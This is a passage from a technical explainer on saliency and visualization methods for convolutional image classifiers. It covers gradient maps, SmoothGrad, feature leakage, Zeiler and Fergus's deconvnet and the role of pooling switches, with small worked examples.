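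Differentiating the class score, or the difference between two class scores, avoids the shrinkage, but researchers still differentiate probabilities. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) multiplies the gradient of a softmax output by the pixel values to draw its maps.

### Inputs that only cancel noise

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) describes a problem that arises even in a linear model. Input x₁ is a signal plus noise, and input x₂ is the same noise alone. The model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly. Its derivatives are 1 and −1, so both inputs have a sensitivity score of 1, although x₂ on its own carries no information about the signal. If the noise is twice as strong in x₁ as in x₂, the right model is x₁ − 2x₂ and the scores become 1 and 4, so the input without any signal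 has the higher score even though the signal is unchanged.

Kindermans and colleagues call the noise a distractor. They distinguish a model's filter (its weights) from the pattern (the direction the inputs move when the signal changes). The filter here is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). A gradient map shows the filter, which depends largely on what the model has to cancel.

Researchers disagree about whether x₂ contributes to the output. Changing x₂ alone changes the output, and Sundararajan and colleagues require that if an input differs from its reference in only one value and the output also differs, that value gets a nonzero share. For a signal of 2 and noise of 3, x₁ is 5 and x₂ is 3, and integrated gradients from (0, 0) assigns them 5 and −3. Kindermans and colleagues would assign 2 and 0, because the other 3 units in x₁ are noise that x₂ removes.

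Both answers seem reasonable, depending on the reader's purpose. An engineer who needs to know what happens if the second sensor breaks should see a large score for x₂, but that score would mislead a doctor who wants to know where a disease shows up in a brain scan. The noise always moves both inputs together and leaves the output unchanged, so the sensitivity score of x₂ describes a change in x₂ alone, which the noise never causes.

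The proposed remedy, PatternNet, replaces each unit's weights with the unit's pattern in the backward pass. It estimates each entry of the pattern from data, as the covariance between that input and the unit's output, divided by the variance of the output. In the example, x₂ does not vary with the signal, so its entry is 0. For units with a ReLU, PatternNet makes separate estimates for when the unit is active and when it is inactive.

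Kindermans and colleagues tested whether distractors matter in VGG-16, a 16-layer ImageNet classifier. They subtracted the estimated signal from each unit's input and measured how well a linear regression could still predict the unit's output from the remainder. The better the estimate, the less accurate this prediction should be. In the higher layers, estimates based on the weights were not much better than estimates based on random directions, while the learned patterns removed far more of the information about the output. This is good evidence that the problem in the toy example also occurs in a real network. But a pattern depends on the data as well as the network, so PatternNet can give different results for the same network if the data change.

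### Why gradient maps look noisy

Gradient maps of photographs are usually speckled, with bright pixels scattered over areas that look irrelevant. Smilkov and colleagues consider two explanations. The network may rely on those scattered pixels, or its derivatives may fluctuate so sharply that their values at a single image mean little. To examine the second, they moved an image in a random direction by a distance too small for a person to notice. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values changed considerably.

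Sensitivity scores in ReLU networks are prone to sudden jumps because these networks consist of linear pieces. The gradient is constant within a piece and changes abruptly at its boundary. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with f = max(x₁, x₂). At (2, 1.99) the scores for x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0, and at (1.99, 2) they are 0 and 1, though the output is 2 at both points. They also moved a handwritten 2 across an image and added up the scores in each quarter of the image. The classifier's output changed fairly little, while the scores fluctuated strongly.

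Depth makes the fluctuations worse, at least before training. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built untrained ReLU networks with one input and 200 units per layer, and computed the derivative at 256 points between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring points had similar values. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, with each value unrelated to the next.

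They proved that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is 1/2^L when L layers separate a unit from the output. A gradient is a sum over paths through active units, and a path counts towards both gradients only if all its units are active for both inputs. In a typical pair, a unit active for one input has a 50% chance of being active for the other, so each layer halves the fraction of paths that the gradients share. After ten layers the correlation is about 0.001. Residual networks, or ResNets, add each layer's input to its output, which gives signals a way around the layer. With suitable rescaling, the correlation in these networks falls only in proportion to 1/√L.

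This result doesn't fully explain the speckles. It concerns untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. Unlike a typical pair, two nearly identical photographs also activate mostly the same units. And the theorem compares gradients at different inputs, whereas speckle is a difference between neighbouring pixels of one map.

*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) gives a more direct explanation, which the small network illustrates. In the backward pass, max pooling turned filter A's derivatives of 1 and 2 into (1, 0, 0, 2), which has gaps. Average pooling would give the much smoother (0.5, 0.5, 1, 1). Striding, in which a filter skips positions as it slides, can also leave an uneven pattern.

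Muzellec and colleagues used the Fourier transform to separate the gradient's fine detail (high frequencies) from its broad shapes (low frequencies). In a 50-layer ResNet, the share of fine detail rose sharply at each max pooling step. The same happened in an untrained copy, so the cause was the architecture rather than training. Replacing max pooling with average pooling clearly reduced the effect.

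They then tested whether the fine detail carries information by removing it from the gradient and using the first-order Taylor expansion to predict the output of a slightly altered image. The predictions stayed almost as good, whereas replacing the gradient with zeros or shuffling its values made them much worse. Filtering the detail out of saliency maps also raised their score on a test that removes and restores pixels, from 0.18 to 0.28, although the filter's cut-off had been chosen to maximise this score on different images. Much of the speckle in convolutional networks therefore appears to be a by-product of how they shrink their feature maps. The filter helped vision transformers less, and their noise may have a different cause.

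### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, adds random noise to the image several times, computes a gradient for each copy and averages the results:

M(x) = (1/n) · Σ ∇S_c(x + noise)

The noise is normally distributed and independent for every pixel. Smilkov and colleagues, who judged the maps by eye, found that they looked best when the noise's standard deviation was 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and that they improved little beyond 50 copies. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad's maps were consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient or integrated gradients. Adding noise to the images during training also made the maps cleaner, and combining this with SmoothGrad worked best.

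Averaging the gradients gives the gradient of a smoothed class score, which is the average score over all noisy copies. The map therefore describes how the network behaves in a neighbourhood of the image instead of at one point. For max(x₁, x₂) at (2, 1.99), noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes the derivatives from 1 and 0 to about 0.53 and 0.47, so swapping the two inputs would hardly alter the map.

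SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies of the input does little to correct for saturation. At (1, 1), the function min(1, x₁ + x₂) has an average derivative of only about 0.0002 under noise with standard deviation 0.2, because almost every noisy copy still lies in the flat region. Derivatives that change sign between copies also cancel in the average, as they can in an average over a dataset. Squaring them before averaging prevents this cancellation, so it is a separate method that keeps pixels SmoothGrad removes.

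Later measurements mostly support the impression that SmoothGrad helps. Muzellec and colleagues measured how much a map changes when a little noise is added to the image, and found 0.67 for plain saliency maps and 0.22 for SmoothGrad. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compared the methods on eight measures. On all eight, SmoothGrad beat integrated gradients, which beat the plain gradient. The stability results are partly expected, since averaging over noisy copies should make a map less sensitive to noise.

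The noise can also push pixels outside the range that real images use. If values run from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 sends a pixel of 0.95 above 1 in 37% of the copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) finds that such copies add extra noise to almost every SmoothGrad map, and puts the proportion at up to 12.62%.

### Do large derivatives mark what a network uses?

Two lines of research give reasons to doubt that saliency maps show what a network attends to, though textbooks still present them that way. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says the network attends to the pixels with large absolute derivatives, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) says the network is "looking at" them.

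Srinivas and Fleuret point out that softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so one can add the same function of the image to every score without changing the probabilities. If a classifier has the scores S₁ = x₁ and S₂ = −x₁, for example, adding 10x₂ to both raises the sensitivity score of x₂ for each class from 0 to 100. In principle, one can therefore make a saliency map look like almost anything without changing any classification.

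Taking the derivative of the difference between two class scores cancels the added function. In the example, this gives sensitivity scores of 4 and 0 both before and after the addition. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so adding the function doesn't affect its gradient either, but Srinivas and Fleuret show that a small, rapid oscillation can distort that gradient. Adding 0.001 · sin(10,000x) changes the loss by at most 0.001 but its derivative by up to 10.

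Gradient maps of ordinary networks show recognisable objects, even though they could show anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a class score also works as a rough model of what images of that class look like. One can treat the score as the logarithm of a probability density over images, up to a constant. Training does not require this density to be realistic, but if it is, its gradient will have a meaningful structure.

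They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with four versions of an 18-layer ResNet. The first had ordinary training, and the second had an additional training objective, called score matching, that makes the implied density more realistic. The third had an objective with the opposite effect, and the fourth had a penalty on the length of the gradient. To judge the implied densities, they generated images by increasing a class score step by step and counted how many a separate classifier recognised.

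| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Opposite of score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient-length penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The clarity of the gradient maps followed the right-hand column rather than accuracy. The maps were clearest for the networks trained with score matching or the length penalty and noisiest for the network trained with the opposite objective, even though that network was more accurate than the score-matched one. Srinivas and Fleuret also used each network's gradients to pick out pixels that were unimportant to the ordinary network. The gradients of the two networks with clearer maps identified these pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did.

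They advise against explaining classifiers with class-score gradients. The mathematical argument shows only that such gradients can be arbitrary, not that ordinary training makes them so. The experiment is more worrying, because a map that suits a network better than its own gradient probably depends more on the images than on how that particular network classifies them. However, all four networks may rely on similar pixels, and the ordinary one may just have a noisier gradient.

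Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the textbook reading more directly. They ranked each image's pixels by the size of the class score's derivative. Then they made one dataset that kept only the top k% of pixels and another that kept only the bottom k%, with the rest set to zero. They trained new networks on each dataset and subtracted the bottom-k% accuracy from the top-k% accuracy. The difference should be positive if large derivatives mark useful pixels, and about zero for a random ranking.

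The results depended on the dataset. For a simple fully connected network on photographs of house numbers, the difference was positive. On Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the ranking was no better than random for most values of k. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever k was below 40%, so the pixels with the smallest derivatives were more useful than those with the largest.

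Retraining measures how much information the pixels contain for a new network, which is not quite the same as what the original network used. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew which part of each image determined its class. Each image has two blocks stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other always contains the same meaningless pattern of lines. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the meaningless block changed almost none of their predictions, but their gradients still highlighted both blocks.

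When the digit was always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues use the term feature leakage for the effect, in which the gradient marks where the evidence lies in other images as well as in this one. They proved that it can occur in an idealised network with one very wide hidden layer. In their simplified data, the signal appears in one of several positions, and the gradient is equally large at all of them and zero everywhere else.

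Feature leakage is less strange given that a derivative measures how the output would change if the input changed. If a network can detect digits in either block, its output should change when strokes appear in the other block, just as the rooster score would change if the flowers did. The derivative is right about this, and the mistake is to treat it as a map of the evidence in the present image. In the simplest version of the data, where the signal is 1 or −1 and everything else is 0, gradient times input would single out the signal. That wouldn't work reliably in BlockMNIST, because the meaningless block isn't black.

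Networks with adversarial training did much better in these tests. In this training, each image is given the small change that most harms the network's answer, and the network learns to classify the altered image correctly. These networks had positive differences on the real datasets, and larger changes to the images during training increased the differences. On the house numbers with k at 10%, they outperformed ordinary networks by roughly 10–30%. On BlockMNIST, their gradients highlighted only the digit.

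Shah and colleagues leave open how adversarial training reduces leakage. A plausible explanation is that a large derivative in the meaningless block gives an attacker an easy way to change the score, so the training suppresses it. Srinivas and Fleuret's length penalty also discourages large derivatives and produced cleaner maps. Neither remedy helps with a network that is already in use, because training with either one produces a different classifier, whose heatmaps don't explain the original network's answers.

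## How does a deconvolutional network carry an activation back to the pixels?

Sensitivity analysis starts from an output, usually a class score, while a deconvnet usually starts from the activation of a single hidden unit, which is the unit's value in the forward pass. Carrying that activation back to the pixels gives a picture of the pattern the unit responded to in one image. Zeiler and Fergus adapted the method from an earlier model that had no classifier and learned from unlabelled photographs.

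### Rebuilding images from sparse feature maps

Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *Deconvolutional Networks*, described an image as a sum of small patterns. Each pattern is a filter f_k, and its feature map z_k records where the pattern occurs and how strongly. To rebuild the image, the network scales a copy of the filter by each value in the map, places the copy at that value's position, and adds up all the copies. For a greyscale image y, the cost to minimise is

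C(y) = (λ/2) · ‖Σ_k z_k ∗ f_k − y‖² + Σ_k |z_k|₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of all entries in the feature maps. The constant λ sets the weight of the reconstruction error relative to the penalty.

Without the penalty, the problem would have no unique solution. The training images had 100 × 100 pixels, while the nine feature maps of the first layer held about 101,000 values, so many different maps could rebuild the same image. The penalty favours sparse maps, which are mostly zero. Suppose the filters are an edge (1, −1) and a dot (1), and the image is the row (0, 0, 2, −2, 0), where negative numbers are darker than average. One edge of strength 2 rebuilds the row exactly with a penalty of 2, while two dots of strengths 2 and −2 do so with a penalty of 4. For λ = 1, the sum of the error term and the penalty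 is lowest, at 1.75, with a single edge of strength 1.5, which leaves a small error but reduces the penalty.

Training alternates between finding the best maps for the current filters and adjusting the filters to those maps. A second layer then takes the first layer's maps as its input, and so on. On pictures of fruit and vegetables or of city streets, the first layer learned oriented edges, the second learned corners, junctions and curves, and the third learned larger groupings such as parallel lines and boxes. Finding the maps was slow because the filters overlap, so changing one value affects the best choice for others. The third layer took 55 seconds for an image of 150 × 150 pixels.

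Each layer in this model rebuilt only the layer below it, so the higher layers had an increasingly loose connection to the image. Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus (2011), in *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning*, made every layer rebuild the image itself:

C_l(y) = (λ_l/2) · ‖ŷ_l − y‖² + Σ_k |z_k,l|₁

Here ŷ_l is the image obtained by passing the maps of layer l down through the filters of all the lower layers. The 2011 model also uses max pooling between the layers and records switches so that the downward pass can put each pooled value back in its place. To find the maps for an image, the model repeats three steps ten times at each layer. First, a gradient step reduces the reconstruction error. A shrinkage step then moves every value towards zero by a fixed amount, and values smaller than that amount become zero. Finally, pooling and unpooling the result updates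 the switches.

Zeiler and his co-authors trained four such layers on 3,060 photographs from Caltech-101, a collection of objects in 101 categories. To see what a feature map had learned, they took its strongest activation in the whole training set and projected that one value down to the pixels. The projections showed edge junctions and curves for the second layer and fairly complete objects for the fourth.

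### What the 2013 version dropped

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) kept only the downward path. Their deconvnet has no cost function or sparsity penalty, and it learns nothing. It serves only to probe a trained classifier, which supplies the activations, filters and switches. Zeiler and Fergus had already used a deconvnet this way on a small scale in *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013), to compare classifiers trained with different kinds of pooling.

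The change made the name "deconvolutional network" misleading. In 2010, the deconvolution was a slow search for feature maps that would add up to the image. This was close to deconvolution in the mathematical sense, which can be used to sharpen a blurred photograph. The 2013 method has no such search, because the classifier computes the maps in a single forward pass. It carries activations back to the pixels with transposed convolutions, which don't invert the convolutions in either method.

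The terminology is still muddled. *Is the deconvolution layer the same as a convolutional layer?* (2016) lists several names for the deconvolution layer, including "inverse", "up" and "backward" convolution.

A true inverse requires solving for the input. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Convolution and Its Applications to Image Restoration*, look for the X that minimises

‖Y − conv(X)‖² + λ‖X − X₀‖²

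where Y is the convolution's output and X₀ is a first guess at the input. The second term is necessary because many inputs can produce the same output. We can apply this to filter A of the small network, whose four outputs are (−1, −2, 1, 2). With a guess of all zeros and a very small λ, the solution is (−1.2, −0.2, 1.8, 0.8, −1.2). This is the original row (0, 1, 3, 2, 0) minus its average of 1.2, so only the overall brightness is missing. The transposed convolution's result, (−1, −1, 3, 1, −2), also distorts the differences between neighbours.

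*Multiscale Adaptive Representation of Signals* (2015) compares the two approaches in a network with two convolutional layers. Transposed filters lost more of the image with each layer, while filters calculated to undo the convolutions reconstructed it almost perfectly from either layer. The network had no ReLUs or max pooling, so those steps cannot explain the difference. However, the comparison shows only one image and rebuilds it from all the activations of a layer. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to see what a single activation responded to, which a perfect copy of the photograph would not show.

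### The procedure, step by step

The procedure begins with an ordinary forward pass, which stores the activations and the switches. The user picks one activation and sets all the others in its layer to zero. The deconvnet then repeats three operations for each layer on the way down:

1. Unpooling puts each value at the position its switch records, with zeros elsewhere in the window.
2. Rectification applies a ReLU to the signal, which removes negative values.
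3. Filtering applies the transposed convolution with the classifier's own filters.

In the small network, take the second pooled unit of filter A, which has an activation of 2. Its switch is position 4.

| Step | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled values in the forward pass | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| All but one set to zero | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Unpooling | (0, 0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Rectification | (0, 0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
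| Transposed convolution | (0, 0, 0, 2, −2) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |

The projection is (0, 0, 0, 2, −2), a bright pixel followed by a dark one. Filter A detects this kind of pattern, and the pattern appears where the filter found it in the image. However, brightness falls by 4 between pixels 4 and 5 of the projection but by only 2 in the image, and filter A would output 4 there if the projection were its input. The shape and position of a projected pattern are therefore more informative than its strength.

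The projection leaves out much of the image. It does not show overall brightness, because filter A does not respond to it. It also omits the smaller fall from pixel 3 to pixel 4, because max pooling kept only the larger fall. The rise from pixel 2 to pixel 3 is missing because it activated filter B, and that activation was set to zero. Projecting filter B's activation separately gives (0, −2, 2, 0, 0). In the published version of their paper, Zeiler and Fergus call this a general shortcoming of the approach, which shows a single activation and not the joint activity of a layer.

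Rectification changes nothing in this example, but it would matter if the signal came from higher up, for example from the class score. That signal would reach B's first pooled unit as a negative number, since the output weight there is −1, and the ReLU would set it to zero. Zeiler and Fergus include this step because the classifier's feature maps are never negative after a ReLU, so a valid reconstruction of those maps should not be negative either. Simonyan and colleagues showed that backpropagation differs from the deconvolutional network in only one of the three operations, the ReLU.

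The last transposed convolution has no ReLU after it, so pixels can be negative, like the −2 above. Zeiler and Fergus subtracted each pixel's average over the dataset before training, which left values between roughly −128 and 128, so a negative pixel in their images is darker than average.

Their classifier also contains contrast normalisation, which rescales activations relative to those in other feature maps. The deconvnet skips this step on the way back to the pixels. In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) backpropagated through the normalisation layers instead and found that this had little effect on the pictures.

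### What the layers respond to

Zeiler and Fergus applied the method to an eight-layer network similar to AlexNet, with which Krizhevsky and colleagues had won the 2012 ImageNet competition. They trained it on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, which took 12 days on one graphics card. They then selected feature maps at random, found each map's nine strongest activations across the validation images, and projected each activation back to the pixels separately. Using nine activations instead of one shows how much the pattern that activates a map can vary.

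| Layer | What its feature maps responded to |
|---|---|
| 2 | Corners, and combinations of edges and colours |
| 3 | Textures, such as mesh patterns, and text |
| 4 | Parts typical of certain classes, such as dogs' faces and birds' legs |
| 5 | Whole objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs |

"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" prints the original image patches beside the projections, which helps show what the deconvnet adds. For most feature maps, the patches alone suggest the theme. An exception is a map in layer 5 whose nine patches seem to have little in common. Its projections show the grass in the background instead of the objects in front of it, which a person looking only at the patches could easily miss.

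However, much of what the pictures show about a unit comes from the choice of images. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that an image that strongly excites a unit is already representative of it before the deconvnet runs, so the projection only has to indicate which part of the image was responsible. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) notes that the deconvnet does not show a learned feature directly, because the switches come from a particular image. A different image with an equally strong activation can give a different picture. The nine strongest activations may also be unusually pure examples, and weaker ones could come from quite different patterns.

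To see how features form, Zeiler and Fergus projected the strongest activation of selected feature maps back to the pixels at eight stages of training, from epoch 1 to epoch 64 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The lower layers settled within a few epochs, while the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50 epochs. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that networks need to train until they have fully converged. Some pictures changed abruptly between stages because a different training image now produced the strongest activation, so an abrupt change is not good evidence that the feature itself changed suddenly.

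### A change to the first layer

Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to find two problems in the first two layers of the original AlexNet design. The first-layer filters captured very fine and very coarse detail but little in between. The second-layer projections showed aliasing, false patterns that appear when a network samples an image too coarsely. They attributed the aliasing to the first layer's stride of 4, which moved the filters four pixels at a time.

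They reduced the first-layer filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels and the stride from 4 to 2. The new filters were more distinctive, fewer of them were "dead", and the aliasing disappeared from the second-layer pictures. Classification also improved. In the results below, top-1 error is the share of validation images for which the highest-scoring class is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which the correct class is not among the five highest-scoring.

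| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Original design, retrained by Zeiler and Fergus | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| 7 × 7 filters and stride 2 | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| Five networks of the original design, as Krizhevsky and colleagues reported | 38.1% | 16.4% |
| Five networks of the new design | 36.7% | 15.3% |

A single network of the new design thus did almost as well as five of the old ones together. This was a substantial improvement, but the winner of the 2013 competition soon outperformed Zeiler and Fergus's published model, with a top-5 test error of 11.7% compared with 14.8% for their best combination of networks.

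It is less clear how much credit the deconvnet deserves. The gap in the first-layer filters is visible without one, because those filters apply directly to pixels and can be displayed as small images. Only the aliasing in the second layer required a projection, and the projection itself may have produced some of that pattern. With a stride of 4, a transposed convolution places copies of an 11-pixel-wide filter four pixels apart, so some columns of pixels lie under three copies and others under two. Huang and colleagues note that such uneven overlap often causes checkerboard patterns. The overlap is more even with 7-pixel filters and a stride of 2, where it alternates between three and four copies.

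The new design also does more computation, which could explain some of its lower error. With a stride of 4, each first-layer feature map has 55 × 55 positions, as in the network diagram in Zeiler's *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2014). A stride of 2 gives 110 × 110, so even with the smaller filters, the first layer needs about 60% more multiplications. Zeiler and Fergus changed the filter size and the stride together, and also gave the second layer a stride of 2, so we can't tell from their results which change helped. The episode is good evidence that such pictures can suggest useful experiments, but weaker evidence that they depict the network's workings accurately.

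### Covering parts of the image

Zeiler and Fergus also checked their pictures with a method that doesn't use the deconvnet. They covered part of a photograph with a grey square and ran the classifier, repeating this with the square in many positions. Each time, they recorded the probability of the correct class, the most probable class, and the total activation of the layer 5 feature map that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

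They call this a sensitivity analysis of the classifier's output, although it involves no derivatives. Covering a region can have a very different effect from what a derivative predicts. If we cover one pixel at a time in the small network with a grey value of 1, the class score, normally 2, becomes 2, 2, 3, 2 and 0 for pixels 1 to 5. Pixels 4 and 5 have the same derivative-based sensitivity score, but covering pixel 4 leaves the class score unchanged, while covering pixel 5 reduces it to 0. When pixel 4 goes from 2 to 1, the fall of 2 in brightness moves from between pixels 4 and 5 to between pixels 3 and 4. Both positions are in the same pooling window, so the pooled value stays the same.

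The result also depends on the shade used to cover a pixel. In the example, pixel 2 already has the grey's value of 1, so covering it with grey changes nothing. Covering it with black would lower the score to 1.

One of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs shows a Pomeranian with a ball. When they covered the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the ball remained visible, the most probable class became "tennis ball". Covering the object also reduced the probability of the correct class in their other two examples, a car wheel and an Afghan hound. They took this as evidence that the classifier locates objects rather than relying only on their surroundings, but three photographs are too few to show how often that is true.

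Zeiler and Fergus used the same technique to test whether the network treats corresponding parts of different animals alike. They covered the left eye, the right eye or the nose in five pictures of dogs and recorded whether each feature in a layer went up or down. Then they measured how often the direction of change differed between two dogs. In layer 5, the average disagreement was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for randomly chosen regions. In layer 7, the values were 0.069, 0.068, 0.069 and 0.073, so the difference between these parts and random regions had almost disappeared. They suggest that this may be because the upper layers distinguish between breeds.

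The activation of the layer-5 feature map fell strongly when the grey square covered the region that appeared in the deconvnet's projection. Zeiler and Fergus regard this as validating their other pictures too. The result supports the location of the projected pattern, since a projection of the wrong region would have failed the test. But the square is too coarse to test the fine lines and textures inside that region that make the pictures so striking.

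The same experiment shows that the part of an image that activates a feature map can differ from the part that determines the class. In the car photograph, the strongest feature map in layer 5 responded to text on the car, but the probability of "car wheel" depended most on the wheel. In the picture of the Afghan hound, the strongest map responded to people's faces, while the classifier was sensitive to the dog. The class score combines many feature maps, so even a correct projection of the strongest one can show a part of the image that has little effect on the classifier's answer.

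## What do pooling switches add to the reconstruction?

A deconvnet uses the activation the user picked and the switches of the layers below it, both from the forward pass. The activation is a single number, while a large network has tens of thousands of switches. A projection may therefore resemble the photograph mainly because of the switches, no matter which unit it is supposed to explain.

### Unpooling as a matrix

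In their 2011 model, which introduced the switches, Zeiler and colleagues write pooling as multiplication by a matrix P. For filter A of the small network and the image (0, 1, 3, 2, 0), the switches are positions 1 and 4, so P is

```
1   0   0   0
0   0   0   1
```

Each row of P has a single 1, in the column of its window's switch. P copies the selected entries of the feature map and drops the rest, turning (0, 0, 1, 2) into (0, 2). Its transpose, with four rows and two columns, performs the unpooling and turns (0, 2) into (0, 0, 0, 2).

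The transposed convolution is also a matrix, so we can multiply the two together. The product has one column for each pooled unit of filter A:

```
 1    0
−1    0
 0    0
 0    1
 0   −1
```

Each column of this matrix is a copy of the filter at the position of a switch. Multiplying the matrix by (0, 2) gives the projection (0, 0, 0, 2, −2). The switch determines where the pattern goes, and the activation determines only its strength.

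With several layers, the image rebuilt from the feature maps z_l of layer l is

ŷ = F₁ U₁ F₂ U₂ … F_l z_l

where F_k is the downward convolution of layer k and U_k, the transpose of that layer's P, is its unpooling. For a given set of switches, this is just a product of matrices, so the reconstruction is linear. Doubling an activation doubles its picture, and the picture of two activations together is the sum of their separate pictures. This makes training easier, because the gradient of the reconstruction error takes only one pass down to the image and one pass back up. The 2013 deconvnet adds a ReLU at each layer on the way down. Doubling an activation still doubles its picture, but separate pictures no longer necessarily add up.

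The linearity holds only while the switches stay the same. If the image changes to (0, 1, 3, 0, 0), filter A's convolution outputs are (−1, −2, 3, 0). The second window's largest value is now at position 3, so the second row of P becomes (0, 0, 1, 0) and the projection becomes (0, 0, 3, −3, 0). The pattern has moved one pixel left, along with the edge in the image.

### Why the model needed switches

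Zeiler and colleagues wanted a small set of filters to cover a large variety of shapes. Edges vary only in orientation and scale, but corners and T-junctions come in so many forms that giving each its own filter would require an exponentially large set. With switches, a single higher-layer filter can combine several edges whose exact positions differ from image to image. Every layer of the 2011 model also rebuilds the image through the switches.

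After each adjustment of the feature maps, the model updates its switches by finding the entry with the largest absolute value in each block. In the first layer, a block covers 3 × 3 positions in three neighbouring feature maps, so each switch selects one of 27 entries and records both its map and its position. A classifier's switches normally record only a position within a single map. After the last update, the switches stay fixed while the next layer trains.

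Because the switches differ between images, the same fourth-layer feature map produced different pictures for different photographs. This was a problem for object recognition, since equal activations in two images could stand for different shapes. Zeiler and colleagues therefore projected each image's 50 strongest top-layer activations down to the first layer and classified the resulting features, which reflected the switches, instead of classifying the top-layer activations directly.

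In *Differentiable Pooling for Hierarchical Feature Learning*, Zeiler and Fergus (2012) describe this as a division between "what" and "where", in which the features hold a pattern's appearance and the pooling variables hold its location. They generalise the switch to a set of weights, one for each position in the window, whose squares sum to 1. Unpooling multiplies the pooled value by each weight. An ordinary switch is the special case with a weight of 1 at one position and 0 at the others.

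Without further restrictions, such weights could store the whole feature map. Filter A's second window contains the values 1 and 2. With the weights 0.447 and 0.894, the pooled value is 0.447 × 1 + 0.894 × 2 = 2.236, and multiplying 2.236 by each weight returns 1 and 2. Zeiler and Fergus rule this out because pooling that loses nothing would not generalise. They require the weights to follow a bell-shaped curve with an adjustable centre and width. The curve also reduced the aliasing in their reconstructions of handwritten digits, since an ordinary switch can move a pattern only by whole positions.

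### Reconstructions with the wrong switches

We can see what switches contribute by replacing them. The table shows three ways of unpooling filter A's second activation for the original image.

| Where the value 2 goes | Unpooled map | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Its switch, position 4 | (0, 0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 0, 2, −2) |
| Always the first position in the window | (0, 0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 2, −2, 0) |
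| Spread evenly over the window | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0, −1) |

Always using the first position puts the edge one pixel too far to the left. Spreading the value makes the edge wider and weaker.

Zeiler and colleagues found similar errors when they rebuilt images from the 25 strongest activations of a layer in the 2011 model. Placing every value at the centre of its window made the lines jitter, and spreading the values evenly blurred them. Object recognition based on the reconstructed features also became less accurate. Discarding the record of which feature map each value came from was much worse and severely deformed the objects. That error cannot occur in a classifier that pools every map separately, so its deconvnet probably depends on the switches somewhat less than the 2011 model did.

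A related experiment in *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* used a classifier. Stochastic pooling picks a position in each window at random, with a probability proportional to the activation there. In filter A's second window, it would pick position 4 two-thirds of the time and position 3 one-third of the time. Zeiler and Fergus projected the third-layer activations for a picture of a horse back to the pixels:

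- With max pooling, many of the horse's edges were visible.
- With average pooling, which has no switches, the picture had no discernible structure.
- With stochastic pooling, the pictures resembled the max-pooling one but had small deformations that changed with each random draw.
- When every position in a window was equally likely, almost all of the structure disappeared, especially if this applied to the lower layers.

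The last result is the most informative because it concerns a single trained network. However, picking a different position can also change the value that the forward pass sends to the next layer, so some of the damage may come from altered activations rather than misplaced ones.

### Deconvolution without pooling

The switches' role is easier to see in a network without pooling layers. Suppose the small network has none, and its output layer multiplies filter A's four ReLU outputs by (1, 1, 2, 2) and filter B's by (−1, −1, 0, 0). A deconvnet that starts with a 1 at the class score passes these weights backward. The backward ReLU sets filter B's negative weights to zero, and the transposed convolution turns filter A's weights into (1, 0, 1, 0, −2). No step used the image, so every image gives the same picture. Starting with the class score instead of a 1 would change only the picture's strength.

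Samek, Binder and colleagues demonstrated this in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), using a network that recognised handwritten digits and had no pooling. They computed deconvolution heatmaps for several images of a 3, some of them slightly rotated. The heatmaps did not rotate with the digits, because they depended only on the network's weights. At best, such a heatmap shows what typically distinguishes a 3 from other digits.

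*Striving for Simplicity* describes a larger example, a network with 12 convolutional layers and no max pooling. It shrinks its feature maps by moving some filters more than one position at a time. Its top-1 error on ImageNet was 41.2%, close to the 40.7% that Krizhevsky and colleagues reported for AlexNet, so the lack of pooling did little harm to its accuracy.

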